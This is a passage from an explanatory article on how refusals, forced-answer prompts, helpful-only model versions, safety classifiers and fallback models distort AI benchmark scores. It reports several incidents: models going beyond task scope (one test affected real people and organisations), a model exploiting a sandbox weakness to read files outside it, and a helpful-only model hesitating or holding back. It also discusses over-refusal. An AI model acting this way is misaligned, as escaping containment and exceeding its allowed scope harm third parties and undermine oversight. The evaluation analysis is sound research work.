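4. They assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the pull towards abstaining and one for difficulty, which follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The model abstains when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The researchers find the ρ that best fits the four counts and convert it with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

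In the 100-question example, the model gets all 60 of its first answers right and 10 of the other 40 right when forced to answer. All its errors are on questions it had abstained from, so its index would be 1. Another model with the same forced accuracy of 70% might abstain on 40 questions at random. It would get 28 of those right when forced, and its index would be 0.

The paper reports results for 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Three of them show how far the index can differ from accuracy:

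| Model | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 would rank far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on accuracy, because Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on most questions, though it was better at choosing which ones to skip. No model had a higher index than Claude Sonnet 4, but its index was still far from 1. When the researchers changed how strongly the prompt encouraged abstention, the index varied about 70% less than the usual measures.

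The index needs a larger test than accuracy does. The paper also cautions against applying it to safety refusals, because if a model declines a virology question in both runs, the method records a wrong answer, and the refusal looks like a well-judged abstention even if the model knew the answer.

### When declining is the correct answer

Some tests include questions that have no answer, and a model scores a point by saying so. Telling the model that it must answer forbids the correct response to those questions.

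In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) measured this effect in 67,221 scored responses from 11 models. The 291 tasks tested whether a model could recognise unanswerable questions, ask for clarification of ambiguous requests, and find errors in a draft solution. Kumar expected shutdown threats to make the models scheme, so some prompts contained a threat, some an instruction to comply, and some both. In the tasks with unanswerable questions, the instruction was to pick a letter from A to D and not to "claim insufficient information".

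The threat alone made almost no difference. The instruction alone, next to a harmless message, lowered accuracy in most models:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 82.4% |

Kumar counts eight of the 11 models as affected. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, fell by 5.5 points, but that drop doesn't meet the stricter significance threshold Kumar used for the main comparison. The small drops for the two Claude models could be due to chance.

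Accuracy fell mostly on questions where declining was correct. With both the threat and the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed. Kumar describes this as a collapse in the model's ability to judge what it knows. Obedience seems an equally good explanation, since the prompt told the model to choose a letter and it did. The score on unanswerable questions then measured whether the model would disobey an instruction to answer, rather than whether it could recognise that a question was unanswerable.

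The overall drops also include more than the effect of demanding an answer. For the error-finding tasks, the instruction falsely told the model that the solution was correct. Only 33 tasks tested clarification, so those results are less certain, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was otherwise stable, scored 20 points lower on them under the threat and instruction together.

### Which words have the effect?

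A follow-up experiment by the same researcher varied the strength of the instruction and collected 5,470 responses from eight models, most of them older. The main part used questions about places that don't exist, such as what the capital of "Zynthoria" is, so the right response was not to invent an answer.

| Instruction | Responses that declined to invent an answer |
|---|---|
| None | 87.6% |
| "Try to answer even if uncertain" | 90.7% |
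| "You must provide direct answers. Do not say I don't know" | 64.7% |
| An order always to answer and never to refuse | 53.7% |
| A threat to shut down or replace models that refuse | 51.5% |

Mild encouragement did not lower scores. The largest drop, 26 points, came with the first instruction that banned "I don't know". The researcher plausibly concluded that the ban caused the drop, but the same instruction also replaced "try" with "must". Separating the two effects would require a prompt with "must" and no ban.

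The models responded very differently to the order never to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still declined every time and GPT-4o declined 95.6% of the time, but Mistral Large's refusal rate fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. Qwen 2.5-72B's refusal rate fell the most, from 100% to 14.3%, though rate limits had cut its sample to about seven responses per instruction, so 14.3% is probably one response out of seven.

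Asking the models to consider whether the prompt was pushing them to make something up raised the average from 53.7% to 73.0%, with the same instruction to answer still in place. This suggests that the instruction had suppressed the models' uncertainty without removing it.

A smaller part of the experiment, with 360 responses, used invented drugs, court cases and hardware. The drop was similar and came at the same point, but the two scoring methods agreed barely more often than chance. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, designed and ran the whole experiment. Fixed text-matching rules scored the main part, which limits favouritism, but independent replication would be valuable.

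### Opinions and judgments

Opinion questions have no answer key, so a forced answer can't be a lucky guess. It can still be a product of the instruction.

The best-known evidence comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024). The paper examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with political statements and offers no neutral option. Many researchers had used the test to measure the politics of language models, usually by forcing them to pick an option. The paper found that models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely, and that their forced answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice.

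Suppose researchers ask a model 100 times whether museums should be free. When the model is allowed to take no side, it agrees 20 times, disagrees 10 times and takes no side 70 times. When it must choose, it agrees 60 times and disagrees 40 times. If the 30 responses that already took a side stay the same, 40 of the 60 agreements come from cases where the model would otherwise have taken no side. Reporting that the model "supports free museums 60% of the time" would therefore mostly describe the effect of forcing it to choose.

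*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 open models how a particular kind of person, such as a Christian or a transgender woman, would label a text. It used three levels of forcing. The unforced prompt only asked the question. The semi-forced prompt added "Only answer with the label", and the forced prompt also told the model to pick one of the options. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

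Forcing had little effect on refusal rates in a logic task where the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 2 13B refused 11.8% of unforced prompts, 13.6% of semi-forced ones and 12.3% of forced ones. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 8.6%, 7.8% and 10.4%. No other model refused more than 0.5% at any level of forcing.

Judging whether a text was offensive produced many more refusals. The last column here follows from each model's overall refusal rate and the number of prompts of each kind:

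| Model | Refused, unforced | Refused, semi-forced and forced combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | About 84% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.3% | About 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | About 8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 52.0% | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.7% | Under 1% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when the prompt doesn't force an answer. That is true of the last three models, but the two Llama 2 models refused more often when the prompt restricted them.

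Some of the unforced refusals may not have been refusals. The researchers counted any response that began with "No," as a refusal, but two of the three unforced prompts asked "would a [persona] classify" the text a certain way. "No, a Christian person would not call this offensive" is an answer to that question. The third unforced prompt began "A [persona] would label this text as", to which "No" is a less natural reply. In the paper's statistical analysis, this prompt produced refusals at about the same rate as the restricted prompts did. Much of the difference between forced and unforced wording may therefore come from how the researchers phrased the question and counted the replies.

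### When is forcing defensible?

Forcing an answer is reasonable when every question has a fixed right answer and the evaluator wants to measure what the model can answer correctly, even when it is unsure. It can make a model that often refuses easier to compare with one that rarely does, if both get the same instruction. It also suits some tests for dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user could type the same instruction. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* gives some evidence that forcing has little effect on the answers a model would have given anyway. Changing the prompt, even to one that forced an answer, usually didn't change whether the answer to a factual question was correct.

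The evaluator should still run the test without forcing first. The two runs together show that the model in the example got 60 questions right, abstained on 40, and got 10 of those 40 right when forced. Blind guessing on 40 four-option questions would also produce about 10 right answers, so there is no sign that the model knew any of the answers it had withheld. If it had got 25 of them right, it would clearly have known more than its first score showed.

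If a test measures honesty, calibration or the ability to recognise unanswerable questions, forcing the model to answer removes the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe. These tests need a prompt that permits abstention, and evaluators should check that the harness hasn't added a line forbidding it.

A forced choice on a question of opinion is informative only if the model's position stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it, such as rewording. A model that agrees that museums should be free ought to disagree that they should charge for entry. If it agrees with both statements, the test has measured its tendency to agree, not its opinion about museums.

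## Can a model be tested without its refusals?

Some refusals persist despite every retry, rewording and instruction to answer. Evaluators can then change the system under test instead of the prompt, by switching off the safety classifiers or using a helpful-only model. For a commercial model, both options require the developer's cooperation.

### What each version removes

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can turn them off without changing the model. A model's own refusals come from its training and remain until further training removes them. The table shows how this affects the influenza question.

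| Version | Classifiers | Refusals the model writes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | On | Present | A classifier blocks the question, or the model declines or answers. |
| Vetted access | Relaxed in the partner's field | Present | A biology partner gets an answer or a refusal. A cybersecurity partner may still get a block. |
| Classifiers off | Off | Present | The model declines or answers. |
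| Helpful-only model | Off | Mostly gone | The model answers, rightly or wrongly. |

Turning off the classifiers may therefore make little difference to a test if the model refuses anyway. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested OpenAI's flagship model before the model's release in November 2026, using versions with full production safeguards, a version with the biology classifiers disabled, and a "railfree" version with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

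One of SecureBio's benchmarks contains requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers disabled, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with production safeguards refused the requests throughout.

Both the early and the updated variant ran without classifiers, but an evaluator could have measured capability on this benchmark only with the early one. SecureBio says the variants share an underlying checkpoint (a saved state of the model), so the model's knowledge of biology probably hadn't changed. A score from a model without classifiers is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the model itself refused.

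Developers' descriptions can obscure this difference. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model "has no safeguards" and reflects underlying capabilities, but also that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. The second description is more accurate. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so its training still affects what it will do. Its scores are probably a good guide to its ability on ordinary mathematics questions, but may not be on sensitive biology questions.

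### Which version do developers test?

Anthropic chooses which version of a model to use for each test and reports its choice in its 2026 system cards. For Mythos 5, it used a helpful-only version when experts probed the model for dangerous knowledge, in trials of how much the model helped people, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. The ordinary version tends to refuse some of those automated tests.

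Other biological tests used the final Mythos 5 because their tasks rarely caused refusals. In one, six teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease or a closely related field, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked.

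A harmless task like this avoids the refusal problem without changing the model. But Anthropic still has to use success at a defensive task to estimate how much the model would help with an offensive one, and six teams are a small sample.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is harder to replace with a harmless task, because it measures whether a model can run a deceptive campaign on its own. Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused. Those refusals couldn't show what the model was able to do, but Anthropic also tested the helpful-only version and found that it fell well short of running an autonomous operation.

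The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better, scoring within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Removing the refusals had made the test possible, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores appeared too close to the maximum to be informative and because the targets were simulated people. The test therefore couldn't show whether the campaign would have worked on real people.

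Anthropic's statements about which version it tested are not always consistent. The Mythos 5.1 system card says all evaluations under the company's risk policy used the final model. Two pages later, it says several scores on biological and chemical tests came from an earlier helpful-only version. The second statement is more specific and probably correct.

This could matter when a score is close to a threshold. On one virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. If that score came from the helpful-only version, a two-point difference between the versions could have put the final model below the threshold. That wouldn't have changed Anthropic's precautions, because the company already treated the model as able to help people make known weapons.

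OpenAI sometimes names the configuration too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond the scope of a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures propensity rather than capability, but the same problem arises. Comparing models requires knowing the configuration of each, and the sentence reporting these results doesn't give Astra's. If Astra had its production safeguards on, they might account for some of the improvement.

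### Does removing refusals change a model's skill?

Switching off classifiers doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't change the model's knowledge. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench to cyber safeguards. The gap therefore doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge.

A helpful-only model has different weights from the final model. The training that removes refusals might also damage other skills or restore some that safety training had weakened. Anthropic's helpful-only models also came from an earlier stage of training than its final models, so any gap in their scores could have more than one cause.

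For Mythos 5, Anthropic did not directly compare the performance of the two versions. It expected their "risk-relevant capabilities" to be broadly similar. That assumption is plausible, but many of the company's biological results depend on it.

Testing a model without its refusals may not measure its capabilities accurately. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for dangerous knowledge complained of overoptimistic plans, figures that turned out to be guesses, and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the ordinary version too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, experts testing the helpful-only version may have underrated the final model.

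Anthropic compared how the two versions of Mythos 5 behaved, using about 1,450 automated investigations of each. Both rarely took harmful actions on their own initiative. One of the largest differences was that the helpful-only version was less consistent. It would write that an AI shouldn't help with a request and then help anyway. These investigations measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the two versions were equally good at biology.

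They do help to explain the transcripts in which the helpful-only model considered refusing or holding back. Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that this hesitation had little effect on its conclusions:

- The model generally helped even after expressing concern, and its answers didn't appear to get materially worse.
- It usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work, so an expert working with it would probably notice any hesitation and overcome it.
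- Several of the most important tests used tasks that weren't harmful, and the model had little reason to hold back on those.

The last reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the model revealing its reasoning. The point about experts doesn't apply to automated tests, where nobody asks the model for a better answer.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

Research on open models provides indirect evidence about whether safety behaviour can be separated from skill. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled a very small share of the weights in three open models to reduce their ability to write harmful answers. The models kept most of their performance on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. The largest drop was in following instructions, partly because the changed models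 refused more often.

The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, which suggests that they had kept the knowledge. A model can therefore stop giving dangerous answers, by refusing or otherwise, and still have the knowledge needed to write them.

This experiment is nearly the reverse of helpful-only training. It removed harmful answers and left the model able to refuse, so its benchmark results don't show how much skill a model loses when a developer removes its refusals. Some of its other findings are still relevant to helpful-only testing.

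When the researchers also prevented the changed models from refusing, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. An evaluator who saw only that text might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge, so removing refusals does not guarantee that a hidden ability will show up in the score.

Safety training also seems to do more than add refusals. The weights that Orgad and colleagues disabled were easier to separate from useful skills in models that had received safety training. In one model, OLMo 3 7B, this separation grew gradually across training stages. If safety training reorganises a model in this way, training it to stop refusing may still leave it different from a model that never received safety training.

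The effects can also spread to nearby topics. For example, the changed models refused more harmless questions about financial advice. A helpful-only model might likewise match the ordinary version in mathematics but differ from it in virology, where safety training probably had more influence. Similar scores on ordinary benchmarks would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out such a difference.

### How to check for lost skill

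An evaluator with access to both the final and helpful-only versions of a model can compare them on the questions that both answer, just as with two wordings of a prompt. For example, if the final version refuses 40 of 100 biology questions and the helpful-only version answers all 100, the evaluator can compare them on the remaining 60.

| Questions | Final version | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
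| The 60 that both answer | 48 right (80%) | 45 right (75%) |
| The 40 that the final version refuses | No answers | 26 right (65%) |
| All 100 | 48%, counting refusals as failures | 71% |

The helpful-only version scores 5 points lower on the shared questions. If it loses as much on the other 40, the final version would have got 70% of those right, or 28. The estimate of the final version's ability is then

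(48 + 28) / 100 = 76%.

The helpful-only score of 71% is much closer to this than 48% is, but it is still 5 points too low.

With 60 shared questions, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 1,100 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tests of dangerous knowledge rarely have that many questions, but the evaluator could add harmless biology questions that neither version refuses. The correction would then be accurate only if the loss is similar for harmless and sensitive questions.

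Whether to correct the score depends on the purpose of the test. Thieves who stole a model's weights would also have to remove its refusals, and they might damage its skills in the process. The uncorrected 71% could be a fair estimate of what they would get, especially if the developer is better at this kind of training than they are. The corrected 76% is better for comparing the model's knowledge with that of a model that never refuses.

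### Who gets access?

METR and UK AISI both tested Mythos 5 before Anthropic released it in June 2026, but at release, companies that run public benchmarks could test only Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* therefore goes too far when it says that Mythos 5 "could not be independently evaluated" because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. Still, other evaluators couldn't check Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores, and their own scores were for a configuration with more classifiers.

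Even Fable 5 was unavailable in practice to some testers. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms because it would have had to give Anthropic its private questions.

The article also argues that testing the model without classifiers wouldn't settle the matter, because the score would describe a version the public can't use. That is a good objection to using the score to guide customers, but not to using it to measure capability.

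Access has since widened somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A company that runs general benchmarks may not qualify. Mythos also still refuses some requests because of its training.

Anthropic says it gives outside safety evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, received preliminary findings four days later, and had the final report by November 13, four days before the public release. In that time, SecureBio found that the model's own refusals were largely missing on one benchmark, and OpenAI responded. OpenAI hasn't released the railfree version that SecureBio tested, so most other researchers can't repeat those tests.

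Evaluators with this kind of access could run each configuration on a public benchmark and publish the scores and refusal rates. Other researchers could then see how much the safeguards affect scores on a test they can run themselves on the public version.

Developers also have safety reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the cyber safeguards used on Fable 5 were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

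Fable 5's classifiers pass most cybersecurity work to Claude Opus 4.8, so if UK AISI had left them on as a precaution, the test would largely have measured the older model. With the classifiers off, the protection has to come from the test environment, and UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Isolation can also fail. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

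## What does a score mean when another model answers the refused items?

Most evaluators can't get a version of a commercial model with its classifiers switched off, so they test the public version. For recent Claude models, they can let an older model answer whatever the classifiers block. This fills the gaps in the results, but the score then measures the combined performance of both models.

### How a request changes hands

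Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, switch from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code records the switch as a separate event in the log, not in the answer, so an evaluator who reads only the answers won't see it.

In the API, the evaluator has to request a fallback. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect explains how this works. The evaluator lists up to three fallback models. If a classifier declines the request, Anthropic's server sends it to the first model on the list, then to the next if that one declines too. The harness receives a refusal only if every model declines. Anthropic decides which models may serve as fallbacks, and for Fable 5 it allows only Opus 4.8.

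Only a classifier can trigger the fallback. If Fable itself writes "I can't help with that", the request stays with Fable and the item will probably score zero, so a composite score can still include refusals.

The fallback also works only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning if the evaluator reaches Claude through the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex or Azure, or sends requests in batches. One evaluator could therefore publish a composite score while another, using the same settings, publishes a score that counts refusals as failures.

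Inspect records which model wrote each response and counts the handoffs for each item, including those by subagents and by any model that does the grading. An item can therefore show a fallback even when Fable did all the work and only the grader's request was passed to another model.

### One handoff in a long task

After a handoff on a single question, Opus gives the whole answer, but in an agent task both models may contribute. LatchBio found that on some of its biology benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. LatchBio therefore recommends a fallback, which lets the task continue from where it stopped.

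Suppose an agent running on Fable needs 40 steps to analyse some hospital data, and a classifier blocks step 15 because a file mentions a virus. Opus takes over at that step. Anthropic's system may then send later steps to Opus without trying Fable first, which UK AISI calls "sticky routing". Even if Fable returns at step 16, it has to continue from the code Opus wrote, including any mistakes.

The fallback model's share of a task can vary a lot. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. Opus 5, the fallback model, completed at least one turn in 72% of the episodes, but under 1% of all turns.

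These two figures are compatible because the episodes were long. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a handoff, 72% of episodes would include at least one by about turn 127. The figures also suggest that most handoffs were brief or came late. If Opus had taken over at a random point in each affected episode and stayed until the end, it would have completed about half the turns in 72% of the episodes, or roughly 36% of all turns.

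Even if Opus answered only a small share of turns, its effect on the score could be large. It may have written one unimportant line or chosen the design for the whole program. Anthropic advises readers to use these results to compare ways of organising agents, such as one agent against a team of five, not as absolute measures of performance. That comparison is sound as long as the fallback affected each arrangement about equally.

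### Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5

Fable 5 refused many biology and cybersecurity questions in the API, so the testing company Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as a fallback to answer them. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), this mainly affected four benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Fable 5 ranked first on all of these except GPQA at its launch, but its scores included answers from Opus.

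On GPQA Diamond, the composite score was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Neither score shows directly how many questions Fable refused or how well it did on the rest, but together they set limits on both:

1. The scores differ only by the refused questions that Opus got right. These make up 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the test.
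2. Opus can't have got more questions right than it received, so Fable refused at least 37.62% of the test.
3. Fable therefore answered at most 62.38% of the test, and it got 55.56% of the test right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.56 / 62.38 = 89.1%.
4. Fable must have answered at least the 55.56% it got right, so it refused at most 44.44%.
5. Opus's accuracy on the refused questions was therefore at least 37.62 / 44.44 = 84.7%.

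This reasoning assumes that both scores are based on the same refusals. That would be true if Vals AI ran the test once and scored it twice, as it says it did for its later Fable 5.1 results. If it ran the test twice, the refusals could differ somewhat and the limits would be approximate.

The 94th place is therefore a poor guide to what Fable 5 knows about science, since at least 89% of the answers it gave were right. The ranking is useful to a programmer who plans to send science questions through the API without a fallback, because more than a third of them might get no answer.

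The same refusals lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. An average over many subjects can hide a large problem in one of them, so anyone choosing a model for a biology laboratory needs the biology results.

### Artificial Analysis's blended scores

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release and published one set of scores, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It recorded a fallback in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, the composite score was 53%, with a fallback on 9% of the questions.

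Opus supplied between 0 and 9 of the 53 points, depending on how many of its questions it got right, so Fable supplied between 44 and 53. Fable's accuracy on the 91 questions it answered was therefore between 48% (44/91) and 58% (53/91).

Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the questions Fable refused, it contributed about 4 points to the combined score and Fable about 49, so Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself would be about 54%.

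The comparison with Opus is more secure than it may look. On the refused questions, the composite and Opus alone should score the same on average, because the same model answers them. Any expected difference between the two totals must come from the questions that Fable answered:

composite score − fallback model's score = (1 − r) × (Fable's accuracy − Opus's accuracy),

where r is the share of refused questions and both accuracies are for the questions Fable answered. The lead was slightly more than 7 points, so Fable was ahead by about 7 / 0.91 = 7.7 points or more on those questions. The composite can therefore show that Fable beat Opus where Fable answered, but it can't show which model knows more about the refused subjects.

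Under this formula, refusals also hide the difference between the models. If Fable had the same 7.7-point lead on the questions it answered but refused half the exam, the composite would lead Opus by only 3.9 points. If Fable refused everything, the composite would equal Opus's score.

Artificial Analysis also used its results to suggest that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, because it has found that open models with higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience tend to be larger. Opus answered 9% of those questions, so the effect on accuracy can't be more than 9 points, but an estimate of Fable's size should use only Fable's answers.

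### How many tasks did Fable hand over in Agents' Last Exam?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional projects from 55 fields, with up to five hours for each attempt. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. On the public set of 152 tasks, Claude Code passed 22.0% with Fable 5 and 15.8% with Opus 4.8, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 24.0% with GPT-5.5.

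*Claude's Benchmark Problems* divides Fable's result into two groups. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where a classifier handed the work to Opus 4.8. The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. These figures don't agree. If d is the share of tasks that changed hands, then

22.8 × (1 − d) + 17.6 × d = 22.0,

which gives d = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. With 35%, the overall pass rate would have been 21.0%.

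The main results table in *Agents' Last Exam* doesn't separate the two groups, but the size of the test helps explain the difference. If each of the 152 tasks counts once, only one set of whole numbers fits both percentages: 23 passes out of the 101 tasks that Fable completed alone, and 9 out of the 51 that another model took over. The second group is 34% of the test, close to the reported 35%. The article's figure of 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on the first group also fits, as it matches 24 passes out of 101.

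The overall figure of 22.0% doesn't match the two groups' combined results, which are 32 passes out of 152, or 21.1%. No whole number of passes gives 22.0%, since 33 would be 21.7% and 34 would be 22.4%. Sun and colleagues ran some tasks more than once, including some with Fable 5, so their overall figure is probably an average over repeated runs. Most likely, about a third of the tasks switched to another model, and the 15% comes from combining percentages based on different runs.

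The same arithmetic gives approximate results for the other agents if the article's 15.8% for Opus 4.8 also refers to the 101 tasks.

| Agent | Passed, of the 101 tasks Fable completed alone | Passed, of the 51 tasks that changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 24 (23.8%) | 12 or 13 (about 24.5%) |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 23 (22.8%) | 9 (17.6%) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 16 (15.8%) | 8 (15.7%) |

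GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each did about equally well on both groups, so the tasks that switched from Fable to Opus don't seem to have been harder. Only Fable's result fell on those tasks, to nearly the level of Opus working alone. We would expect this if Opus did most of the important work after the switch. But with 51 tasks, the margin of error on each pass rate is about 11 points, and the difference between 9 passes and 12 could easily be chance.

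### Tasks, turns and tokens

Published fallback rates use different units, so readers can't compare them directly.

| Test | Share that involved a fallback |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index, Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 | About 4% of output tokens |
| Vals AI, SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74% of tasks |
| Anthropic, ProgramBench with several agent arrangements, Fable 5.1 | 72% of episodes and under 1% of turns |
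| Anthropic, Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 | 3.4% of trials |

The figure for Fable 5.1, from Artificial Analysis (2026), counts the text that the fallback models wrote rather than the tasks they answered, so the first two rows don't show that fallbacks became half as common from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. For example, if 8 of 100 tasks are short science questions that Opus answers in 2,000 tokens each, and Fable uses 20,000 tokens on each of the other 92, then Opus answers 8% of the tasks but writes less than 1% of the tokens.

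For a test of single questions, the most useful figure is the share of questions the fallback model answered, because it sets an upper limit on how much the fallback can change the score. In agent tasks, the share of tasks with any handoff to the fallback sets the same kind of limit. The shares of turns and tokens the fallback produced show how much work it did, but neither sets a limit on its effect on the score.

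### Anthropic's own comparisons

Anthropic can run the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for these scores.

If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 to 5.5 points, so it is borderline statistically significant. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, since both configurations attempted the same 66 tasks.

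The system card's description of this test doesn't specify what happened to the tasks that Fable's classifiers blocked, and the block rate needed to explain the gap depends on this. If blocked attempts scored zero and were otherwise typical, a block rate of about 8% would be enough (5.1 / 60.9). If a fallback model took over blocked attempts completely and passed 52.3% of them, as Opus 5 did on the full test, about 59% of all attempts would have to have gone to the fallback (5.1 / 8.6). That share would be smaller if the fallback did worse than Opus 5, which may be the case here because Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

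Anthropic states how it scored tasks where safeguards intervened on other benchmarks, but the rule varies. In OSWorld 2.0, where agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, these tasks scored zero for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, they scored zero for Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 could pass them to a fallback model. Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Some of that 14.3-point improvement may come from the more generous rule, but the two scores don't show how much.

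Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks that involve many applications, is easier to interpret because Anthropic published the counts. Fable 5.1 passed 252 of 324 trials (77.8%). In 11 of the 324 trials, Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. The other models in the comparison, including Opus 5, which scored 80.6%, ran without classifiers.

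The four ended trials can't explain Fable's lower score, because passing all of them would have raised it only to 79.0%. If Opus 4.8 failed all 11 shared trials and Fable would have passed them and the other four, Fable's score without classifiers would have been 267 / 324 = 82.4%. If Opus 4.8 passed all 11 and Fable would have failed all 15, Fable's score would have been 241 / 324 = 74.4%. Opus 5's score lies within that range, so the test doesn't show whether Fable or Opus 5 is better at these tasks.

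Opus 4.8 alone scored 79.9% on Toolathlon, slightly higher than Fable 5.1 with its fallback. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume a composite score is a cautious estimate of the newer model's ability.

### The fallback model's behaviour

A handoff also changes how the system behaves. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations per model, each generally consisting of many simulated conversations, to look for harmful or dishonest behaviour with the safeguards on. Fable 5.1 could fall back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, and to Opus 5 on biology and AI research. Mythos 5.1 had no cybersecurity classifiers, and its other classifiers could end a conversation but not pass it to another model.

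The fallback made Fable 5.1's results slightly worse on several measures, because the model that took over sometimes behaved worse than Fable. That model was also less capable, so any help it gave with a harmful request was probably less useful. Anthropic notes that when scores are this low, the measures mostly reflect a model's willingness to give slight help, not how dangerous the help is.

An evaluator who tests Fable without its fallback could miss bad behaviour that users will see. With the fallback on, some of the replies come from Opus, which is a problem for anyone studying Fable's own character.

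### Should evaluators publish composite scores?

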